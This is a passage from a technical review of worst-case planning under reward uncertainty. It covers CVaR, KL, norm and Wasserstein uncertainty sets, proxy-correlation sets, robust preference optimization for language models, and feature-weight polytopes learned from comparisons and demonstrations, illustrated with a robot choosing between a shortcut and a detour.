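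The sample minimum therefore corresponds to a tail fraction that shrinks, or a radius that grows, as the planner draws more samples, which is why the minimum keeps falling. With a fixed tail fraction of 5%, the planner averages the worst 50 of 1,000 samples or the worst 500 of 10,000, and the average settles at the posterior's CVaR. In the yard, the typical sampling error is about 0.3 with 1,000 samples and 0.1 with 10,000. The exact CVaR, −18.3, is far enough above −20 that the robot takes the shortcut practically every time.

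A KL ball of fixed radius works similarly. Spreading the weight evenly over the k worst of N samples uses ln(N/k) nats, so a radius of ρ is enough to put all the weight on the worst e^(−ρ) share of the samples, for any N. At the yard's switching point of 3.125 nats, that share is 4.4%.

None of this helps if the sample is too small for its tail fraction. Javed and colleagues thinned the posterior to 20 samples for their tests with demonstrations, so with a 5% tail, the rubbish-collecting robot's CVaR was its return under the single worst sample. The robot was in effect trained on a blend of its mean and minimum returns. BROIL's machine-replacement plan used a 1% tail of 2,000 samples, so its CVaR averaged the worst 20.

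Small tail fractions are unreliable even with larger samples. At a tail fraction of 1%, the shortcut's exact CVaR is only 0.7 below the detour's return. With 1,000 draws, ten of them in the tail, the robot takes the shortcut in about one of every six runs.

More draws would fix that, but they can't correct a tail with the wrong shape. The next table gives the shortcut's exact CVaR for the three posteriors used earlier, each of which gives θ a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4.

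| Tail fraction | Uniform | Normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −16.6 | −18.3 | −18.9 |
| 1% | −16.9 | −20.7 | −26.2 |
| 0.1% | −16.9 | −23.5 | −45.6 |

At 5%, the robot takes the shortcut under all three. At 0.1%, the worst case depends mainly on the shape of the prior's tail, as it did with large raw samples. If the tail is so heavy that the probability of falling more than x below the median shrinks no faster than 1/x, CVaR is minus infinity at every tail fraction, and its sample estimate keeps falling as N grows.

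The KL ball fails much sooner. Its formula works only if the average of exp(−X/η) is finite for some η, and a power-law tail makes that average infinite for every η. The adversary can move a tiny amount of probability to an extremely bad candidate, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of how bad the candidate is. Under the Student's t posterior, the shortcut's worst expected return is minus infinity for any radius above zero. A planner that works from samples gets a finite number, but that number falls without limit as N grows, as the minimum does.

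Even with a normal posterior, the KL ball needs more samples than CVaR. At the switching point, the worst distribution is normal with mean θ = −10 and standard deviation 4. It has 23% of its probability below −13, but usually at most one of 1,000 posterior draws falls there, so the worst case estimated from samples tends to be too optimistic. For most posteriors over rewards, whose tails come largely from the prior, CVaR with a tail fraction of a few percent is the safer choice.

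### Rewards that the posterior excludes

Reweighting cannot bring in a candidate reward with zero posterior probability. Under the cap, zero times 1/τ is still zero, and in a KL ball, giving the candidate any probability makes the divergence infinite. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, checked this numerically by raising the loss from a zero-probability disaster from 50 to 1,000. The KL ball's worst case didn't change. With a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far probability moves, the worst case rose by 807.5.

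A planner that works from samples also gives zero probability to every reward it did not draw. If no reward in a small sample penalizes lava, no tail fraction or KL radius will make the robot avoid it.

Some budgets do let the adversary add new candidates. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, describe CVaR as deleting the most favourable part of a distribution, and compare it with replacing a share ε of the distribution with anything at all. For a planner, the worst case is then

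$$(1 - \varepsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_P[X] + \varepsilon \, \inf_{w} \, w \cdot \mu,$$

where the infimum is the lowest return over all conceivable candidates. Swapping P and Q in the divergence also lets new candidates in. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, calls the result a likelihood ambiguity set. With radius ρ, the adversary can move a share 1 − e^(−ρ) of the probability to candidates that the posterior excludes.

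If rewards have no lower limit, both alternatives make the shortcut infinitely bad. The engineer has to set a limit, and the plan may depend on it. Suppose θ can't be lower than −B. Replacing 5% of the posterior gives the shortcut a worst expected return of −10 − 0.05B, so the robot takes the shortcut if B is 100 and the detour if B is 300.

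## Balls around a single estimated reward

Most of the sets described so far start from a posterior, but often an engineer has only one reward function, such as the weights a designer wrote or the best fit from a training run, and no estimate of how wrong it is. The simplest uncertainty set is then a ball, which contains every reward function within a chosen distance of that one, called the nominal reward. With no probabilities to work from, the engineer has to choose both the radius and the distance measure.

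### The worst reward in a norm ball

Write ŵ for the nominal weights and w = ŵ + δ for a candidate. The ball contains every candidate whose error δ has a norm, or size, of at most α. A plan with feature expectations μ returns ŵ·μ + δ·μ, and the adversary makes the second term as low as possible. Every norm has a dual norm, which is the largest dot product μ can have with a vector of size at most 1:

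$$\|\mu\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} u \cdot \mu.$$

The adversary takes the u that attains this maximum, reverses it and multiplies it by α. The worst return is therefore

$$\min_{\|w - \hat{w}\| \le \alpha} w \cdot \mu \;=\; \hat{w} \cdot \mu - \alpha \|\mu\|_*.$$

Three norms are common, and each gives the adversary a different kind of budget.

| Norm of the error | Limit on the adversary | Worst choice | Penalty |
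|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | No weight moves by more than α | Move every weight by α against the plan | α × sum of the absolute feature expectations |
| 2-norm | The squared errors add up to at most α² | Move each weight in proportion to its feature expectation | α × square root of the sum of their squares |
| 1-norm | The absolute errors add up to at most α | Spend everything on the largest feature expectation | α × the largest absolute feature expectation |

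In the yard, suppose the engineer is sure of the step penalty and has a nominal value of 0 for θ, the weight of the unfamiliar patch. Because only one weight is uncertain, all three norms with radius α give the same set, the interval from −α to α. The shortcut's worst return is −10 − α and the detour's is −20, so the robot takes the detour once α exceeds 10.

### Feature units decide the shape of the ball

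If the step weight is uncertain too, the robot instead takes the shortcut at every radius. With the infinity-norm, the detour's worst return is −20 − 20α and the shortcut's is −10 − 11α. The other two norms lead to the same choice, because an error in the step weight counts twenty times on the detour and only ten times on the shortcut. Enlarging this ball makes the robot prefer short routes, regardless of what they cross.

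The units of the features matter just as much. Suppose the patch is a metre long and the engineer records its length in centimetres. The shortcut's feature expectation for the patch is then 100, the weight applies per centimetre, and the shortcut's worst return under the same infinity-norm is −10 − 110α. This change of units alone makes the robot stop taking the shortcut at a radius of about 0.11, although it never did so when the patch counted as 1.

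The remedy is to divide each error by a scale σᵢ, the size of error that seems plausible for that weight. Changing the units of a feature then changes σᵢ by the same factor, and the plan stays the same. For the infinity-norm the penalty becomes

$$\alpha \sum_i \sigma_i |\mu_i|.$$

Suppose the patch again counts as 1, its weight has a scale of 1, and the step weight has a scale of 0.05. The robot then drops the shortcut at a radius of 20. If the step weight's scale is 0.1 or more, the robot keeps the shortcut at every radius. The engineer who hoped to avoid a posterior still has to judge how uncertain each weight is compared with the others, because choosing a radius doesn't determine those relative uncertainties.

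### A ball over every state and action

A planner without features can put the ball around the whole reward table, with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. The plan's discounted visits d(s, a) then take the place of feature expectations. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, give the worst reward in closed form. For a ball in the p-norm around a nominal reward R₀, it is

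$$R_{\text{worst}}(s, a) = R_0(s, a) - \alpha \left( \frac{d(s, a)}{\|d\|_q} \right)^{q - 1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The adversary lowers the reward most where the plan visits most often. Multiplying each reduction by the number of visits and summing gives a total loss of α‖d‖_q, which matches the dual-norm formula.

| Ball | Reduction in reward at (s, a) | Behaviour it encourages |
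|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | α everywhere | None in an endless discounted task; shorter routes in a task that ends |
| 2-norm | α × d(s, a) / ‖d‖₂ | Spreading visits over many states and actions |
| 1-norm | α, divided among the most visited pairs, and zero elsewhere | Lowering the highest visit count |

The infinity-norm has no effect on the choice of plan in an endless task because every plan has the same total of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), and so the same penalty.

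None of these penalties depends on which places are unfamiliar. In the yard, suppose the two routes share no cells and the planner uses the 2-norm without discounting. The penalty is α√10 for the shortcut and α√20 for the detour, so the shortcut scores better than the detour at every radius. Above a radius of about 3.2, the planner does better still by choosing between them with a weighted coin toss, because that spreads out its visits. As the radius grows, the probability of taking the shortcut falls towards two-thirds, so even with a very large radius the robot would cross the patch most of the time. Gadot and colleagues' approach also works with weighted norms, which would let an engineer give the patch a larger scale than ordinary ground.

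The penalty depends on all of the policy's visit frequencies, so changing the action in one state changes the worst-case reward in others. Gadot and colleagues therefore improve the policy by gradient steps. They prove that, for norms strictly between the 1-norm and the infinity-norm, the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. For larger problems, they train an estimate of the visit frequencies alongside the policy.

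They tested this version on two simulated control tasks, a car in a valley and a four-legged robot, with ten training runs each. The reward included a penalized zone, and they moved its boundary for the test. When the boundary was far from its position in training, their policies did better than those from ordinary training and those trained on a variety of altered rewards. Their policies also did better than those from ordinary training when the reward had not changed, so part of the gain may come from the general benefits of a penalty term, which can steady training, rather than from robustness.

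Conversely, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that planning with certain standard penalty terms is equivalent to worst-case planning over a set of rewards. An engineer who adds such a penalty for other reasons has therefore also chosen an uncertainty set, perhaps without knowing it.

### Moving probability away from the estimate

A Wasserstein ball applies the same idea to probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. When the reference is a single estimate, all the probability starts at ŵ, so the distance to a distribution Q is just the average of ‖w − ŵ‖ under Q. The ball of radius α contains every Q for which that average is at most α. For any of them,

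$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w \cdot \mu] \;=\; \hat{w} \cdot \mu + \mathbb{E}_Q[(w - \hat{w}) \cdot \mu] \;\ge\; \hat{w} \cdot \mu - \|\mu\|_* \, \mathbb{E}_Q\|w - \hat{w}\| \;\ge\; \hat{w} \cdot \mu - \alpha \|\mu\|_*.$$

The adversary reaches this limit by moving all the probability to the worst reward in the norm ball. So for linear returns, the two balls give the same penalty and the same plan. In the yard, the robot again drops the shortcut at a radius of 10.

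Moving 1% of the probability to θ = −1,000 uses the same average distance as moving all of it to −10, and lowers the expected return equally. The Wasserstein ball is therefore less sensitive to far-fetched rewards than the earlier budget, which let the adversary replace 5% of the posterior with anything. With a radius of 10, the shortcut's worst expected return is −20 whether θ can fall to −100 or −300.

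*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) gives the same penalty for a ball around any reference distribution, with the average reward in place of ŵ. A Wasserstein ball around a full posterior therefore uses only the posterior's mean. With a radius of 5, the robot takes the shortcut whether θ has a standard deviation of 4 or 40. An engineer with a good posterior should choose a method that uses more of it.

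A KL ball around a single estimated reward contains only that estimate, whatever its radius, because it can't include a reward to which the reference distribution gives zero probability. The robot therefore plans as if it had no uncertainty.

The planner can avoid this by starting from a distribution of rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model against a learned reward model. The paper replaces the reward model's single score for each response with a distribution of scores, then uses KL robustness to reduce each distribution to a single, more cautious score. If the scores are normally distributed and the planner penalizes the adversary by η per nat of divergence, the cautious score is the mean minus the variance divided by 2η. Developers who train several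 reward models already use a rule of this form when they subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of units by measuring distance through the behaviour of a reference policy, for example one learned from expert demonstrations. They first shift and scale the proxy so that its reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the states and actions this policy visits. Call the result g̃, and let r stand for a correlation in this part. The uncertainty set contains every reward function g that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and whose correlation with g̃ there is exactly r. (Choosing another mean or standard deviation would shift or stretch every plan's worst return equally, so the best plan would be the same.)

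Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument is shorter. Every member of the set has the form

$$g = r\,\tilde{g} + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\; u,$$

where u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with g̃. The candidates form a sphere around r g̃ with radius √(1 − r²). The distance between two rewards is their root-mean-square difference over the reference policy's visits. Filling in the sphere leaves the worst case unchanged, by the convex-hull fact, so the correlation set is in effect another norm ball. Its units come from the reference policy.

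Next, let L(s, a) be the share of time the plan spends on a state and action, divided by the share the reference policy spends there. The plan's average reward is the average of L × g over the reference policy's visits. The ratio splits into three parts,

$$L = 1 + m\,\tilde{g} + e,$$

where m is the plan's average proxy reward and e is whatever remains, with mean 0 and no correlation with g̃. The usual measure of how far the plan departs from the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence, χ², the average of (L − 1)². It equals m² plus the average of e², so e has a root-mean-square size of √(χ² − m²). The adversary can choose only u, and the worst u points directly against e. The plan's worst average reward is therefore

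$$r\,m \;-\; \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}.$$

The planner maximizes this expression, which favours plans that earn a high proxy reward and penalizes departures from the reference policy that don't raise the proxy reward. The reference policy itself scores 0. If the true reward is in the set, any plan with a positive score beats the reference policy on the true reward.

Suppose a careful plan stays in a region where the reference policy spends one-ninth of its time and the proxy reward averages 2. If the plan divides its time within the region as the reference policy does, L is 9 inside the region and 0 outside, so χ² = 8. Suppose a bold plan stays in a region where the reference policy spends one twenty-sixth of its time and the proxy reward averages 3. If it also divides its time within its region as the reference policy does, χ² = 25.

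| Plan | Average proxy reward m | χ² | Worst average reward, r = 0.8 | Worst average reward, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Bold | 3 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

At r = 0.8 the planner chooses the careful plan, and the bold one might be no better than the reference policy. At r = 0.9 the bold plan is slightly ahead.

Liu and colleagues compare their method with the earlier Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. ORPO maximizes the proxy return minus a constant times √χ², so it also penalizes the part of a departure that raises the proxy reward. As r falls towards zero, ORPO's constant levels off, while the penalty's weight relative to the proxy term in the max-min formula, √(1 − r²)/r, grows without limit.

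### Results, and the places the reference policy never visits

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, regulating blood glucose, watering tomatoes in a gridworld and training a language model. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward used commute time. The table gives averages over five training runs, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

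| Task | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −1.0 | 1.3 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Tomatoes | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Language model | −1.8 | −0.1 | 8.3 | 5.4 |

The max-min planner achieved better worst cases, as it was trained to do, and Liu and colleagues also picked the training value of r that gave the best one. ORPO did better on the true reward in three of the five tasks. That comparison favored ORPO because its penalty is tuned on the true reward, which a real designer couldn't consult.

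A worst case of −19,600 comes from a reward function that no traffic engineer would have intended. Liu and colleagues therefore also computed the worst case over a narrower set, in which the reward had to be a sum of the proxy's three features with non-negative weights. In the traffic task, this changed ORPO's worst case from catastrophic to mild (−0.69) without any change to its policy. The max-min planner scored −0.06, and a planner trained against the narrower set scored +0.20. When they recomputed the worst case using the features of the true reward, including commute time, the planner trained against the narrower set fell to −0.12, while the max-min planner stayed at −0.06. In the pandemic task, the planner trained against the narrower set fell from +0.65 to −0.17, which was still better than the max-min planner's −1.11. Training against the narrower set fully protects a planner only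 if the set's features include those in the true reward.

The correlation doesn't constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, and the ratio L is infinite there. In the yard, if the reference policy always takes the detour, the shortcut's worst return is minus infinity for any r below 1. Occasional visits help only a little. Suppose the reference policy spends one in 10,000 of its steps on the patch, and the shortcut spends a tenth of its steps there. The patch alone then adds 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to χ², which at r = 0.9 gives a penalty of roughly 4.4 standard deviations.

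In practice, the planner estimates L with a neural network that learns to distinguish the plan's visits from the reference policy's. If the network is trained too little, its ratios are too moderate in unvisited places, and the policy may enter those places. In the traffic task, ORPO spent 0.038% of its time in such places. Training the network for longer cut this to 0.018%, and the max-min planner spent no time there.

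The worst-case figures in the table exclude trajectories that enter unvisited places, because a single visit could make the result minus infinity. Excluding them can change which method looks better. In the tomato task, ORPO with the longer network training had a better worst case (−1.09) than the max-min planner (−1.37), but it spent 0.0031% of its time in unvisited places, compared with 0.0010% for the max-min planner. If those visits are included, the max-min planner is ahead only if the lowest possible reward is below about −13,500, and the reference policy's data provides no evidence about how low that reward could be. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unvisited places for any policy, which Liu and colleagues think may be a failure of the network.

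### Balls around preference data

Recent methods for training language models from human preferences also use KL and Wasserstein balls, but usually put them around the preference data instead of the reward. Most build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, DPO computes a margin

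$$h = \beta\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

and minimizes the loss ln(1 + e^(−h)). Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a scaling constant. The margin grows as the model shifts probability towards the preferred response.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, train against the worst distribution of comparisons near the training data, because future users may have different preferences from the people who labelled it. With a KL ball, the adversary can only reweight the recorded comparisons. It does so by the same kind of exponential rule as for candidate rewards, giving the most weight to the comparisons the model gets most wrong. A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary alter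 the comparisons themselves. For a small radius, this amounts to adding a penalty equal to the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the examples. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation ball to protect against changes in the prompts.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the training preferences emphasized fear, and the test preferences shifted gradually towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed steady. Xu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on standard benchmarks. The KL version scored higher than DPO on following instructions (75% versus 62%) and mathematics (22% versus 3%), but lower on multi-step reasoning (36% versus 44%).

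Much of those gains may come from a weak baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same Llama model with ordinary DPO on different data, and it scored 75.4% for following instructions and 19.5% for hard mathematics. They also tested Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein version on smaller models, with user groups, prompts and preferences all changing at once. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 76.4% to 78.8% with a Qwen model but fell from 82.6% to 81.2% with a Llama model.

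Jian and Yang's own method uses separate Wasserstein balls for the mix of user groups, the prompts and the preference labels. The ball around the labels has a simple solution. Let the adversary reverse each label with a probability of at most ρ. Reversing a label changes the margin from h to −h, which raises the loss by exactly h, so the adversary does it only when h is positive. The worst expected loss is

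$$\ln(1 + e^{-h}) + \rho \max(0, h).$$

Ordinary DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin h grows, whereas this loss is lowest at h = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 for ρ = 1% and 2.9 for ρ = 5%. Training therefore doesn't push the model to complete confidence in any one label. A KL ball around a recorded label couldn't have this effect, for the same reason that it fails around a single reward. With all three balls, the Qwen model's accuracy for the worst-off group was 79.9%.

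*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the distance in a Wasserstein ball may not reflect what people consider similar. This is the problem of feature units again, but here nobody can list the features. The paper also notes that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

A ball around the data protects against a change in who is judging or what they are asked, but gives little protection against a reward that the comparisons never tested. If no comparison involves the patch in the yard, reweighting them provides no evidence about θ.

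*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) is an exception, because it puts the set around the reward model. Its set contains every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then trains the language model to maximize its improvement over its previous version under the least favourable of these reward models. As with the confidence region built from comparisons, though, if no comparison involves a patch, only the engineer's choice of a class of reward models limits that patch's weight.

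## Feature-weight polytopes

A ball sums up what an engineer knows as one estimate and one radius. Often the engineer knows several separate facts instead, for example that crossing the patch is never a bonus, or that the designer would cross it to avoid a long enough walk. Facts like these are linear inequalities on the reward weights. The weight vectors that satisfy all of them form a feature-weight polytope:

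$$W = \{\, w : a_j \cdot w \ge b_j \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, m \,\}.$$

A feature-weight polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a polygon when two weights are uncertain. Each inequality removes everything on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). The engineer needs no prior, but every inequality has to be true.

### Where the inequalities come from

The simplest inequalities restrict a weight's sign or size. If the patch in the yard is never a bonus, its weight θ is at most 0. An engineer who is sure that crossing it is no worse than taking 12 extra steps can add θ ≥ −12.

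Comparisons give inequalities too. If the designer prefers a plan with feature expectations μ_a to one with μ_b, then

$$w \cdot (\mu_a - \mu_b) \ge 0.$$

Suppose the engineer asks the designer, "Would you cross one patch to save 6 steps?" Each step has a reward of −1, so a yes means 6 + θ ≥ 0, or θ ≥ −6.

| What the engineer knows | Range of θ | Shortcut's worst return | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
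| Bounds only | −12 to 0 | −22 | Detour |
| Bounds and a yes | −6 to 0 | −16 | Shortcut |
| Bounds and a no | −12 to −6 | −22 | Detour |

A yes to any saving of fewer than 10 steps would be enough for the shortcut.

These answers give usable bounds only because the step penalty fixes the scale. Otherwise the set would contain every non-negative multiple of each candidate, and a plan's worst return would be zero or minus infinity. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to fix the scale: keep every weight between −1 and 1, require non-negative weights that add up to 1, or set the value of one benchmark option to 1. Fixing the step penalty at 1 works like the third.

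Demonstrations give the largest number of inequalities. If a demonstrator's plan, with feature expectations μ_E, is within ε of the best possible return, then

$$w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every achievable } \mu.$$

There is one inequality for every plan the demonstrator could have followed instead.

### Finding the worst-case plan

For a fixed plan, the adversary's problem is a linear program. Suppose the planner can write the plan's feature expectations as a sum of the vectors a_j with non-negative multipliers y_j. Then for every w in the polytope,

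$$w \cdot \mu = \sum_j y_j\,(a_j \cdot w) \;\ge\; \sum_j y_j b_j.$$

The duality theorem of linear programming says that the best choice of multipliers makes this limit exact, provided the worst return is finite. The planner can therefore search for the plan and the multipliers together:

$$\max_{\mu \in M,\; y \ge 0} \; \sum_j y_j b_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j y_j a_j = \mu.$$

The multipliers are useful in themselves, because y_j is the rate at which the plan's worst return rises as the engineer tightens inequality j.

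Another method uses the polytope's vertices. Every point in a bounded polytope is a weighted average of its vertices, so by the convex-hull fact the planner needs to check only the vertices. Suppose a second yard has two unfamiliar terrains with weights θ₁ and θ₂, both between −8 and 0. The designer has also agreed to cross one cell of each to save nine steps, so θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ −9. These constraints define a polygon with five vertices. The last column gives the return of a 10-step path that crosses one cell of each terrain.

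| θ₁ | θ₂ | Return of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 |
| −8 | 0 | −18 |
| 0 | −8 | −18 |
| −8 | −1 | −19 |
| −1 | −8 | −19 |

The worst return is −19, so the path beats a 20-step detour. Without the inequality on the sum, both weights could be −8 at once, and the worst return would be −26.

Listing vertices soon becomes impractical. Twenty weights with separate upper and lower bounds need only 40 inequalities, but the resulting box has more than a million vertices. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore generate the constraints as they need them. For worst-case planning, the loop is:

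1. Find the best worst-case plan against a short list of weight vectors.
2. Find the weight vector in the whole polytope under which that plan does worst.
3. If the plan's return there is below its worst return on the list, add the vector and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the second yard has two 10-step shortcuts instead of the mixed path. Shortcut A crosses two cells of the first terrain, and shortcut B crosses two cells of the second terrain. The loop starts with the vector (0, 0).

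| Round | Best plan against the list | Worst return on the list | Worst return over the polygon | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −10 | −26 | (−8, −1) |
| 2 | B | −12 | −26 | (−1, −8) |
| 3 | A or B by coin toss | −19 | −19 | None |

In the worst case, each shortcut alone is worse than the detour, but choosing between the shortcuts by coin toss is better than the detour, because the two terrains can't both be at their worst. The loop finds this plan with three of the five vertices. In every round, the best achievable worst-case return lies between the two returns in the table, so the planner can also stop once the gap between them is small.

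McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, tested a version that builds up the list of plans in the same way. A robot had to cross a hall while an opponent chose where to place hidden sensors, and each placement gave a different vector of costs.

| Map | Possible cost vectors | Time for the full linear program | Time for the loop | Rounds |
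|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 57 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18 s | 30 |

A shortage of memory slowed the full program on the largest map, but the loop was also much faster on the small maps. The loop is fast because it needs to add only a few plans and cost vectors. If it had to add all of them, it would be slower than the full program.

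### Doing at least as well as a demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use a very simple polytope. They assume that the engineer knows the sign of each feature and has coded all of them so that more is better. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the polytope a simplex. The planner maximizes its worst-case advantage over a demonstrator:

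$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w \in W} \; w \cdot \left(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\right).$$

Each vertex of the simplex puts all the weight on one feature, so a plan's score is its smallest advantage over the demonstrator across all features. The best score is never negative because some plan does at least as well as the demonstrator for any fixed weights, and swapping the maximum over plans with the minimum over weights doesn't change the value.

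The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best plan for them. It then reduces the weights of features on which the plan compares well with the demonstrator, so the others count for more, and plans again. The final policy picks one of these plans at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with an earlier algorithm that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations.

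| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Worst-case algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Worst-case algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With no demonstrator at all, the worst-case algorithm also drove at medium speed without collisions or off-road events.

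The improvement over the demonstrator comes entirely from knowing the signs. If the engineer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the engineer does this for every feature, any plan that departs from the demonstrator scores worse than the demonstrator under some weight vector, so the planner can do no better than imitate.

### Demonstrations that shrink the set

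Syed and Schapire's method uses the demonstrator's performance as a benchmark, not to restrict the weights. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses demonstrations to remove candidates. It keeps every weight vector under which the expert is within ε of optimal, and the planner maximizes its worst-case return over that set, without subtracting the expert's return. Unlike inverse reward design, this requires no probability distribution over rewards.

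They give an example with two routes and two candidate rewards. The expert's route returns 100 under the first candidate and 70 under the second, while the other route returns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both candidates stay in the set, because the expert's route is never more than 20 below the better route. The worst-case planner takes the other route because it returns 90 under either candidate, while the expert's route could return only 70. A planner that has to do at least as well as the expert under both candidates takes the expert's route, because the other route returns 10 less under the first candidate.

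The same thing can happen in the yard. If the demonstrator takes the shortcut but may be up to 2 steps short of optimal, the demonstration implies only that θ ≥ −12. The planner then takes the detour, even though the demonstrator took the shortcut.

An expert's inequalities are too numerous to list, but solving one planning problem checks a weight vector against all of them. The planner finds the best plan under those weights. If that plan beats the expert's by more than ε, the weight vector is outside the set, and the plan gives an inequality that excludes it. Several experts in different environments can each add inequalities, provided the same weights apply in every environment.

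Huang and colleagues prove that this check is enough to find the exact worst-case plan in polynomial time. Their faster approximate method alternates between the planner and the adversary. The planner finds the best plan for the sum of the adversary's past weight vectors plus random noise, and the adversary finds the worst weight vector for the sum of the planner's past plans plus random noise. After T rounds, the worst-case return of the averaged plan falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, this method took 325 rounds and about 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

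In the main test, an expert moved through a 10-by-10 gridworld with four terrains. The worst-case planner then worked in a 50-by-50 gridworld where a fifth terrain covered 20% of the cells. The baseline planner had the true weights of the four familiar terrains and a random weight for the fifth. Over 100 runs, the worst-case planner never crossed the fifth terrain, while the baseline did. When moves went in a random direction 10% of the time, the worst-case planner kept further from the fifth terrain but sometimes slipped onto it.

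The only limit on the fifth terrain's weight was the assumption that every weight lies between −1 and 1. The test therefore shows that the method can apply preferences about familiar terrains to a larger map, but its caution about the new terrain came from that assumption.

In their second test, additional evidence made the planner less cautious. A cart had to balance a pole on a track with two marked zones of unknown reward. One expert had worked with only the left zone, which carried a penalty, and the other with only the right zone, which carried a bonus. Given only the first expert's policy, the worst-case planner stayed in a narrow strip between the zones. It also moved into the right zone when the second expert's policy was added.

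### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which a demonstrator is optimal. It need not involve features, since each state and action can have its own reward.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the definition to any feedback that restricts the reward, including comparisons and imperfect demonstrations. Its method intersects the resulting sets and chooses the output with the smallest worst-case loss over the intersection. That loss also measures how much the feedback leaves undecided.

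They illustrated the idea with a road containing three kinds of object, whose values to a simulated person were 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task was to estimate how much more the person valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, the feasible differences still ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so either policy could have been the one the person preferred. The midpoint, 0.2, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward can be wrong by as much as 1.64.

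Their algorithm has guarantees for finite data, but it requires at least one reward that strictly satisfies every inequality. No reward can do that if the engineer declares a demonstrator exactly optimal, so each demonstration needs some tolerance.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit ε on how far it falls short of optimal. Each added demonstrator either shrinks the set of candidate reward functions or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators cover enough different situations, the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if nobody demonstrates a near-optimal plan.

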